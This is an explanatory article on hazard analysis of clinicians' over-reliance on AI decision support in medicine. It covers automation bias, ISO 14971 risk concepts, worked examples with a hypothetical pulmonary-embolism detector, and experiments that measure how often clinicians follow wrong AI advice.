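# Hazard Analysis of Clinicians' Over-Reliance on AI Decision Support

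## What over-reliance is and what a hazard analysis does

Decision support software gives a clinician a finding, a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals use it to mark suspicious areas on scans, score patients' risk and suggest diagnoses, and many of the newer products use AI models trained on past cases. These models make mistakes, and hospitals usually rely on the clinician to catch them. Over-reliance means accepting or depending on an AI output more than its reliability in that case warrants. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system can cause harm. A hazard analysis of decision support has to cover cases in which the software is wrong and the clinician accepts its output.

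A hospital might run an AI on every CT scan ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot stuck in the arteries of the lungs. When the software detects a possible clot, it marks the image and moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist reads each scan, marked or not, and writes a report. A ward doctor then treats the patient based on the report, usually without opening the images.

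One night the software flags a streak in a lung artery as a clot, but the streak is only uneven contrast dye. The radiologist has some doubt but defers to the flag and reports an embolism. The ward doctor starts an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting, and the patient, who has a stomach ulcer, bleeds badly. The radiologist has made a commission error, which means acting on an AI output that is wrong. A week later the software misses a small clot in a side branch. The radiologist has forty scans waiting, skims the unflagged one and reports no embolism. The patient goes home untreated and collapses two days later from a larger clot. Missing something because the AI did not flag it is called an omission error.

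How the clinician and software divide the work affects which of these errors can happen. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and grouped the arrangements into three broad modes: the AI assists or acts as a second reader, it sorts cases by urgency, or it drafts something that a human verifies and signs. The clot finder does the first two jobs. Because it reorders the list, a scan with a clot it misses waits longer to be read, and careful reading cannot undo the delay.

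### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms for these failures come from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary act of switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for how this affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

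Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each of the two operator failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, summarized earlier research as showing that operators often make both errors.

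In the hospital, disuse is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct AI outputs. A radiologist who has closed dozens of false flags may close a true one without reading it. An example of abuse would be a manager buying the clot finder and then, because of it, requiring each radiologist to read more scans per shift. That decision makes radiologists more likely to skim scans, even though none of them has yet done anything wrong. Parasuraman and Riley likewise argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

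Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Complacency is monitoring the automation, or the material it has already processed, less closely than the automation's reliability justifies. The radiologist who doubted the streak but deferred to the flag showed automation bias. The one who skimmed the unflagged scan was complacent, and arguably biased as well, because the absence of a flag had replaced a search. The terms overlap, and writers do not strictly separate them. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) attributes both commission and omission errors to misuse and over-reliance.

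### Why the rate of agreement is a poor measure

How often clinicians agree with the software is a poor measure of over-reliance, because it counts accepting a wrong output the same as accepting a correct one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the clot finder processes 1,000 scans, of which 100 contain an embolism. It detects 90 of them, misses 10, and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 clear scans, so it is right on 945 scans and wrong on 55. One radiologist accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. Another accepts all 55 wrong outputs and rejects 55 correct ones. Both agree with the software 94.5% of the time, but the first makes no errors and the second makes 110.

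The same figures show that a single accuracy number is a poor guide to how much checking an output needs. Of the 135 flags, one in three (45) is false, while about one in 87 of the 865 unflagged scans (10) hides a clot. A flag is therefore far more likely to be wrong than the absence of one, although a missed clot may harm the patient more than a false flag. These proportions also depend on how common embolism is among the patients scanned. If only 20 scans in 1,000 contained an embolism and the software performed as before, 49 of its 67 flags would be false. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms of this kind, which occur when whoever sets the alarm threshold has not considered how rare the condition is.

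Reliability varies from scan to scan too. Software that does well on clean images may do much worse when the patient breathed during the scan or the dye arrived late, so trust that suits a clean image can be over-reliance on a blurred one. The radiologist can only estimate the software's reliability on a given scan, from the image quality and from experience of where the software tends to fail. Whether a report is correct doesn't prove whether the radiologist over-relied on the software. A radiologist can search a scan properly and still miss a clot, and someone who signs off fifty unflagged scans without looking has over-relied on all fifty, even if none contained a clot. Vaishya and Vaish apply the same idea to training surgeons. They want trainees to justify their reasoning rather than aim to agree with the AI, and they argue that a trainee who disagrees for good reason may be more competent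 than one who agrees correctly without understanding why.

### From software error to injury

A hazard analysis should find problems like the fifty unread scans, even though they caused no harm. It therefore needs terms for danger that apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. Makers of medical devices, including software, take these terms from ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's risk management standard, which regulators widely expect them to follow. ISO published the current edition in 2019 and confirmed it in March 2025 (ISO, 2019).

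ISO defines harm as injury or ill health in people, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. A sequence of events usually leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation, and harm may or may not follow. In an example from the practitioner's guide *ISO 14971 Basic Concepts*, the hazard for a device that should be sterile is microorganisms, and a breach in the packaging may expose the patient to them.

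Software poses no microbial hazard, and on its own it may pose no physical hazard. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators align their approaches, describes the hazards of software as mostly "information-related" in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). The information may be wrong, late or missing, and the hazard reaches the patient through what someone does with the information.

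This leaves some freedom in where to place the hazard. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, an explainer from the Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a software bug that causes the wrong medicine to be displayed. The patient takes the medicine and suffers an allergic shock. The bug, the display and the medicine all fit the definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. One convention treats the last link before the hazardous situation as the hazard, which in this case is the wrong medicine. Under another, the hazard is the device's outward misbehaviour, in this case the display.

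The clot finder's manufacturer might well define the hazard as a missing or false flag, since the flag is its product's final output. A broader definition is more useful to a hospital, in which a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. By that definition, the hazard is a wrong report in the patient's record, and the two nights can be analysed as follows.

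| Link in the chain | Missed clot | False flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The software scores a small clot below its threshold | The software scores a streak of dye above its threshold |
| Events that follow | No flag appears; the radiologist skims the scan | A flag appears; the radiologist defers to it |
| Hazard | The record holds a report of no embolism | The record holds a report of embolism |
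| Hazardous situation | A patient with a clot goes without treatment | A patient with an ulcer and no clot receives an anticoagulant |
| Harm | Collapse from a larger clot | Severe bleeding |

Under either convention, the radiologist's acceptance is a link in the chain, and an analyst who stops at the flag, noting only that a radiologist will review it, has left that link out. That omission is hard to justify under ISO's definitions, which include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", whether deliberate or not, and by professionals as well as lay people. (Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" more narrowly, to mean only over-reliance.) If the instructions require a full reading of every scan, then skimming the unflagged ones is a strong candidate for foreseeable misuse.

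Severity is easier to estimate than probability. IMDRF offers a five-level scale (negligible, minor, serious, critical and catastrophic), and both harms in the table would fall towards the upper end. IMDRF notes that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software fails, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the rest from other factors where possible. This discards information when an AI's miss rate is known, but it focuses the estimate on the clinician's check. Assume that the software has missed a clot, and that one in four patients with an untreated clot comes to serious harm. If the radiologist finds 80% of the clots that the software misses, the chance of serious harm is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. If the radiologist relies on the absence of a flag and finds only 40%, the chance triples to 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%, even though the software has not changed.

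### What goes into an analysis, what comes out and who does it

An analyst starts from a description of the device's medical purpose, its patients and users, where and when it is used, the form of its output, and how its software will change over time. IMDRF attaches questions to each of these. Several bear directly on over-reliance, such as whether users have adequate time to review the basis for the output, whether there are so many notifications that users stop noticing them, and whether the software creates a single point of failure, where one error is enough to cause harm.

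IMDRF applies the questions to software that searches health records for people with prediabetes. The matter is not urgent, the clinician has time to review the output, and other data inform the diagnosis, so the software is not a single point of failure and the risk is comparatively low. The clot finder is riskier because its results are urgent and the ward doctor has little besides the report to go on. It is nominally not a single point of failure, since a radiologist reads every scan, but over-reliance can make it one in practice, and the workflow diagram would not show the change.

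A hazard analysis produces a list of hazards, the paths that lead to them, some judgement of their importance, and proposals for safeguards, meaning anything that prevents a hazard or limits its consequences. For example, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, examined the decision support of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a system of thousands of alert rules managed by three or four people. The MIT team interviewed staff and drew a boundary around the clinicians, the software and the technicians who maintain it. It named six kinds of loss, from a patient's death to burnout among staff, and worked back from them to hazards and then to scenarios. In one scenario, a clinician fails to order a test that best practice calls for because earlier wrong alerts have destroyed trust in the system. This harm arises from under-reliance,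 so a search confined to over-reliance would have missed it. The team does not regard its lists as exhaustive. Its recommendations include a formal owner for the rules.

The manufacturer is first responsible for the analysis. ISO wrote the standard for manufacturers, and its guidance, ISO (2020), explains that they must maintain the process throughout the life of the device, with top management answerable for it. The manufacturer must also set criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard specifies no acceptable levels. But the manufacturer knows little about working conditions that the hospital does know, such as how many scans one radiologist reads there at three in the morning. ISO allows others involved in a device's life cycle, such as the hospital, to use the same process. In practice, neither may do the analysis. Thomas and colleagues found no sign that the department's software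 vendor was carrying out an effective hazard analysis, and no apparent government requirement for vendor or client to do one before use.

Analysts can choose among several families of methods. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, lists failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) among the structured approaches to risk analysis. In FMEA, the analyst goes through a process step by step, lists how each step can fail and scores each failure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the MIT team's method, treats accidents as failures of control and feedback among people, software and organisations. A bow-tie diagram places causes on the left, one event in the middle and consequences on the right, with safeguards on the lines between them. Task analysis breaks a person's work into its component actions and looks for likely errors in each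 one. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) models how everyday work varies and how ordinary variations can combine to cause an accident even when no single step has failed.

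## How a clinician comes to accept a wrong output

The radiologist who reported a streak of dye as a clot and the one who skimmed an unflagged scan went wrong at different points. A clinician goes through roughly five steps between the software's output and the signed report: receiving the output, directing attention, deciding whether to verify the output, gathering and weighing evidence, and making the decision. The steps overlap, and a skilled reader may complete them all in seconds, but different working conditions disturb different steps.

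### The output arrives

Automation bias is more likely when the output comes early, according to Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for the NHS based on interviews and literature. If an early prediction is superficially reasonable, users may stop searching for evidence against it. With the clot finder, the scan's place at the top of the list reveals the result before the radiologist has opened the image.

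Health Education England's interviewees cautioned that staff may also come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk, particularly under pressure. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

The form of the output matters too, though the evidence is uneven. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. An overlapping set of 22 showed that the format matters, because some formats added mental load or led users to infer more certainty than the AI's output warranted. Generative models can also present a finding in fluent prose. A box drawn around a streak shows only where the software found something, whereas a drafted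 sentence reporting "acute embolism in the right lower lobe" reads like a colleague's finished work, even if both are based on the same score. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a narrative review, calls it a plausible concern that assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Attention goes elsewhere

Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that attention plays a central part in each. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The person attends less to the automated task because it seems to run without help.

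*Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes complacency as partly "learned carelessness". People generally avoid mental effort, and they adopt a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. For a radiologist with forty scans waiting and a telephone ringing, the obvious place to save effort is a scan the AI has not flagged. Something similar can happen within a flagged scan, where the mark draws the eye to one artery and a second clot elsewhere may get only a glance.

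Challen and colleagues write that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. The last two conditions depend on staffing and rosters, so an analyst who works only from the manufacturer's description of the software will not find them. Computer logs can't show whether a clinician was paying attention either, because a tired radiologist can scroll through every image of a scan and take in very little, and the log will look the same as after a careful reading.

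### Deciding whether to verify

If checking an output takes as long as doing the task unaided, the software saves time only when the clinician skips the check. When the software flags an artery, a radiologist can check the flag by looking at that artery, but checking an unflagged scan means following the arteries through both lungs, which amounts to reading the scan from scratch. Radiologists are therefore much more tempted to skip the check when a scan is unflagged.

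In a 2017 review of research on automation in medicine and other fields, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera pointed out that automation bias occurs in some single tasks, although the prevailing view had been that it occurs only when people juggle several. They suggested that the bias depends on how complex it is to verify the automation's output. However, they compared tasks from different studies that also differed in other ways, so their evidence shows an association but doesn't establish the cause.

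Some outputs may be impossible to check in the time available. Janhonen and colleagues argue that software has replaced the clinician's decision, regardless of how the vendor describes the software, when no clinician could assess the factors behind a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time. That test seems too strict for images. A radiologist can see whether an artery contains a clot without knowing how the software found it. The test fits risk scores better, because a doctor who examines the patient may find nothing that confirms or refutes a predicted 12% chance of deterioration.

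Whether a clinician checks an output also depends on their trust in the automation and their self-confidence. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites 1992 work by John Lee and Neville Moray on the trade-off between trust and self-confidence, in which users who trust the automation more than their own judgement are more likely to accept its output.

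### A long run of correct outputs

Reduced checking can be a sensible response to reliable software. In the invented figures for the clot finder, 10 of the 865 unflagged scans contain a clot. At the detection rates assumed earlier, a radiologist finds eight of the ten by reading carefully and four by skimming. If a careful reading takes six minutes longer, reading all 865 scans carefully takes an extra 86.5 hours and finds four more clots, or about one every 22 hours. A radiologist with a long queue might well do more good by using those hours for other patients. Skimming changes the result in only about one unflagged scan in 216, but when the software has missed a patient's clot, skimming halves the chance that the radiologist finds it.

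A radiologist who skims also notices fewer of the software's misses, so the software looks more reliable and there seems to be less reason to read carefully. In those 865 scans, the careful reader notices eight misses and the skimmer notices four. At that rate, the skimmer has an even chance of reading about 150 unflagged scans in a row without noticing a miss. A patient who returns with a larger clot could correct the skimmer's impression of the software, but only if someone tells the radiologist who read the first scan. According to Health Education England, users are known to become less critical of any technology that works well in routine practice, particularly if its failures are rare or go unreported.

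The average miss rate can also mislead because errors cluster. Challen and colleagues warn that software given a kind of input it was not trained on may keep making confident but wrong predictions of low risk that a busy clinician does not question. Suppose that 100 of the 865 unflagged scans are blurred and that eight of the ten missed clots are among them. One in about 12 of the blurred scans then hides a clot, compared with one in about 380 of the others. Skimming may be defensible for the clear scans but is reckless for the blurred ones, and the absence of a flag does not distinguish the two. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust follows such differences in capability. A radiologist whose trust is right on average can still have poor resolution.

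### Gathering and weighing the evidence

A clinician who does check may still weigh the evidence badly. Anchoring is the tendency for an initial piece of information to have a disproportionate influence on a later judgement, whether or not the information is accurate. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

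A pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. This gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Giving the advice some weight is reasonable because it usually makes sense to average two independent estimates made in good faith. It becomes over-reliance when the advice is poor and the clinician is able to recognise that.

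Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model whose accuracy varied widely from image to image. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, so the two counted almost equally. No group repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how far the experts' estimates would have changed on a second look anyway. More accurate second estimates would tend to be closer to the AI's whenever the AI was right, but that can't easily explain why the AI's estimates still had an influence, though a weaker one, when they were inaccurate.

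A partial shift toward the AI's output matters more when the final answer is yes or no. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that the streak is a clot, takes the flag to mean 90%, and weights the two equally to reach 60%. If the radiologist reports an embolism whenever the chance seems to exceed 50%, the flag changes the report from negative to positive even though the radiologist never fully believed it.

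A clinician's first impression can also distort how they weigh an AI output. Health Education England describes confirmation bias as accepting an output uncritically because it agrees with one's intuition, so that one error compounds another. Rejection bias means dismissing an output without due consideration because it contradicts that intuition.

### Making the decision

Clinicians can become more certain when the software's output matches their own judgment. In the pathology experiment, the experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had AI support, and higher confidence in the AI-assisted estimates was correlated with greater reliance on the AI. It is unclear whether people rely on the AI more when they feel confident, or feel confident because its output matches their judgment.

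Clinicians may not notice that an output has swayed them. Janhonen and colleagues describe a randomised crossover study from 2023 in which automation bias played a part in nearly half of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance. In interviews, the clinicians denied that the software had misled them. An analyst who only asks staff whether they rely too much on AI will probably get a reassuring answer. Much of the research has a similar weakness. In Strong and colleagues' review, 41 of the 57 studies that explicitly measured trust did so mainly by self-report.

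A ward doctor who reads the radiologist's signed report of an embolism cannot tell whether the radiologist reached that finding independently or started from the software's flag.

### Disputed conditions: time pressure and experience

A 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues lists many factors that may promote automation bias, including inexperience with the task, mental load, trust in the system and interface design. Later work has not established which of these factors have a consistent effect, or in which settings. Findings on time pressure and experience contradict each other.

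In theory, time pressure uses up mental capacity and so increases reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment that found more reliance under time pressure and another that found less. In their own study, a ten-second countdown raised the average reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means full adoption. Yet the experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. These errors averaged 28 percentage points from the true value with the countdown and 19 without it, but this is weak evidence because the cases were few and the errors varied widely. A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of a night shift, which comes from the number of patients waiting.

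Findings on experience may conflict partly because the word covers both skill at the task and familiarity with the software. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell as years in the profession rose, although only two of the 28 participants had worked for less than five years. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a similar pattern among mammography readers, with experience reducing the effect of wrong advice but not removing it. Janhonen and colleagues, however, hold that experts are no better protected from complacency than amateurs, because complacency is partly learned. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient safety article, cites Goddard's review for the findings that confidence in one's own decisions reduces reliance, while familiarity with a technology can dull vigilance and lead clinicians to doubt their instincts. A consultant who has used the clot finder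 for three years has more confidence and more familiarity, and nobody can infer from seniority alone which will have the stronger effect.

An analyst can turn each condition into a question about a particular workflow. The last column gives a rough judgement of the evidence that the condition increases over-reliance.

| Condition | Question about the workflow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early output | Does the clinician see the output, or a clue to it such as a place in the queue, before forming an opinion? | Fairly good; anchoring is well documented, timing in clinical work less so |
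| No flag taken as "normal" | What do clinicians actually do with a case that the software has not flagged? | Moderate; partly from interviews |
| Costly verification | How long does a proper check take, compared with doing the task unaided? | Moderate; inferred from comparisons between studies |
| Competing tasks | What else must the clinician attend to while reviewing outputs, and how late in the shift? | Good for competing tasks |
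| Rare errors and little feedback | How would a clinician learn that an accepted output was wrong? | Moderate; the mechanism is well understood |
| Uneven reliability | Can the clinician recognise the cases that the software handles badly? | Moderate; depends on the product |
| Time pressure | How many minutes does the workload leave for each case at the busiest hour? | Conflicting |
| Inexperience at the task | Could the least experienced person on duty do the task without the software? | Fairly good, with exceptions |
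| Familiarity with the software | How long have staff used it, and has their checking changed since they began? | Conflicting |
| Agreement with a first impression | Does anything prompt the clinician to look for contrary evidence when the software agrees? | Moderate |
| Fluent text or persuasive explanation | Does the output look more certain than the software's record on such cases justifies? | Mixed for explanations; untested for fluent text |

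## Experiments that measure how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

Researchers measure over-reliance by giving clinicians wrong advice and recording how they respond. Some researchers plant the errors, while others study the mistakes a working model makes. Published results range from clinicians reversing about 2% of decisions to their accuracy falling by 60 percentage points. The results vary partly because tasks and clinicians differ, but much of the variation arises because researchers used different denominators and comparisons.

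### Counting harmful reversals

Most experiments use one of two measures. The first compares clinicians' accuracy when they receive wrong advice to their accuracy on the same or similar cases without advice. For the second, clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the advice, and researchers count how many correct judgements the clinicians reverse after wrong advice.

The hypothetical clot finder wrongly flags 45 of 1,000 scans. Suppose a radiologist first reads every scan without the software and correctly reports 40 of those 45 as clear. After seeing the flags, the radiologist changes ten of the 40 correct reports to embolism and leaves the five wrong reports unchanged.

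| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy on falsely flagged scans | 40/45 − 30/45 | From 89% to 67%, or 22 points |
| Reversals as a share of all scans | 10/1,000 | 1% |
| Reversals as a share of falsely flagged scans | 10/45 | 22% |
| Reversals as a share of falsely flagged scans first read correctly | 10/40 | 25% |

All four results describe the same ten mistakes. The 25% is the closest measure of over-reliance, because a false flag could lead the radiologist into a new error only on those 40 scans. A hospital can use the 1% to estimate how many wrong reports to expect, but only if the software errs as often there as it did in the experiment. If the experiment had included the same 45 false flags but only 45 correct outputs, the same ten reversals would have given a rate of 10 in 90, or 11%, instead of 1%.

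An analyst who sets the probability of software failure to 1 needs another figure, the share of false flags that end up in the report. That share is 15 of 45, or 33%, which includes five scans the radiologist would have got wrong without any AI.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) uses a correction rate, the share of initially wrong diagnoses that clinicians correct after AI assistance, and a misleading rate, the share of initially correct diagnoses that they wrongly overturn. The misleading rate covers cases in which the AI was right as well as those in which it was wrong, so it tends to fall as the AI becomes more accurate, even if clinicians examine its output no more carefully.

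### Reading images

Some of the largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment, published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

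These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice because the baseline is accuracy with correct advice rather than with no advice. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own. Correct suggestions would then have raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40, so only about 40 points of the 60-point gap would be harm from wrong advice.

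In the tumour cell experiment, a working model produced the errors. Rosbach and colleagues had trained it on breast cancer images from one dataset and applied it to images from three. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, as a product might when a hospital uses it on unfamiliar material.

To count reversals, the researchers turned each estimate into a decision about whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the sample, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may sequence a sample with too few tumour cells and get a false negative. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, the experts changed their decision to match the AI's. The change corrected an error in 29 of these and replaced a correct decision with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation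 bias rate of about 7%, and note that earlier studies in other specialties found rates between 6% and 11%.

The chance that an expert follows a wrong estimate must be higher than 7%, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments. For example, if the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, it would have given the 28 experts wrong advice in 140 assessments. If the experts were initially right in 100 of those, they would have abandoned 38% of their correct answers. Experts might have changed some of those 38 answers on a second look even without the AI's advice.

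With AI, the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one, even though harmful moves across the cutoff for sequencing outnumbered helpful ones. For example, suppose 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. An expert first estimates 8%, sees an AI estimate of 30% and settles on 26%. The error has fallen from 12 points to 6, but the expert now wrongly considers the sample fit for sequencing. A hazard analysis should track the decision rather than the size of the error, because the laboratory acts on the decision.

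The experts distinguished to some extent between good and bad AI estimates. When the AI was closer to the truth than the expert had been, the AI's estimate had a coefficient of 0.74 in the statistical model and the expert's own earlier estimate had a coefficient of 0.26. When the AI was further from the truth, the coefficients were 0.30 and 0.64.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) measures benefit and harm separately in radiography by comparing each participant's accuracy before and after AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. Students gained almost as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points). If people respond the same way however often the AI errs, feedback improves overall accuracy when the AI is right in more than about 26% of cases,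 or 42% for students.

That count, by which almost any product would be worth using, treats all errors as equally serious. The students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall but fell by 3.4 points on examinations that showed disease. A missed disease is usually the more dangerous error, so accuracy fell where mistakes were likely to do the most harm.

### Advice in words

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report a trial that tested the effect of errors in a language model's written advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the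 researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the leading diagnosis alone was 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively. These scores appear to average all six cases. If so, and if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap in leading-diagnosis accuracy on those cases was about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

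No group worked without AI, so this trial, like the mammography experiment, can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have. It also doesn't show that the training was useless, because Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw advice from CORA, a working system that looks up medical texts and gives an answer with citations. Any wrong advice came from CORA's own errors. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own, for a total of 736 decisions.

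Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. Those 17 reversals are 35% of the 48 decisions but only 2% of all decisions. The 2% figure is low because CORA was rarely wrong, so it understates how often physicians followed wrong advice. The 35% estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 48 decisions, and its confidence interval runs from about 22% to 49%.

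The physicians also rated whether the citations supported CORA's answer. When they thought at least one citation supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The citations may have persuaded them, but physicians who already found the answer convincing may instead have read the citations more generously, since Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random.

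Clinicians can accept wrong advice without trusting the software. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported trusting incorrect recommendations less, on average, than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. They may have found those recommendations plausible or hard to check.

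### Wrong labels and contrary outcomes

Unlike the experiments above, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians would learn from the consequences of following bad advice. The researchers used the survey platform Prolific to recruit 105 participants for one experiment and 118 for another, all of whom described themselves as doctors. Each participant saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

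In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
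| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The participants treated according to the labels and ended up believing them. Their own choices made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, they withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients on average, too few to show how such patients do without it. In the second, they treated about 23 of the 30, and about 16 of those recovered. Untreated patients recovered just as often, but without that comparison the treatment looks successful. Feedback on outcomes may therefore do little to correct over-reliance unless someone also arranges a fair comparison.

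It is uncertain how much of this is specific to AI. No group saw unlabelled patients or labels from another source, and an earlier study by the same team, which did not emphasise AI, found a similar pattern among members of the public. The label also cannot explain why participants rated a useless drug 47 for patients whom the AI had called less sensitive. That rating may reflect people's tendency to credit a treatment when many patients recover after it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the classification may have been reasonable at first, since it was all the participants knew about the disease, but this defence weakens as participants see more patients' outcomes.

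Participants' attitudes towards AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought this system was. This differs from most of the literature. In the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), clinicians' prior attitudes influenced whether they accepted recommendations in 10 of 11 studies. Incorrect advice lowered performance in 9 of 10 studies, which is among the review's most consistent results. Other work agrees with that result, including a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues that used systematically biased recommendations.

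### Clinicians who reject the advice

Wrong advice lowers accuracy on average, but clinicians often resist it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, patient chart, monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians chose doses of two treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before and after seeing recommendations that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones.

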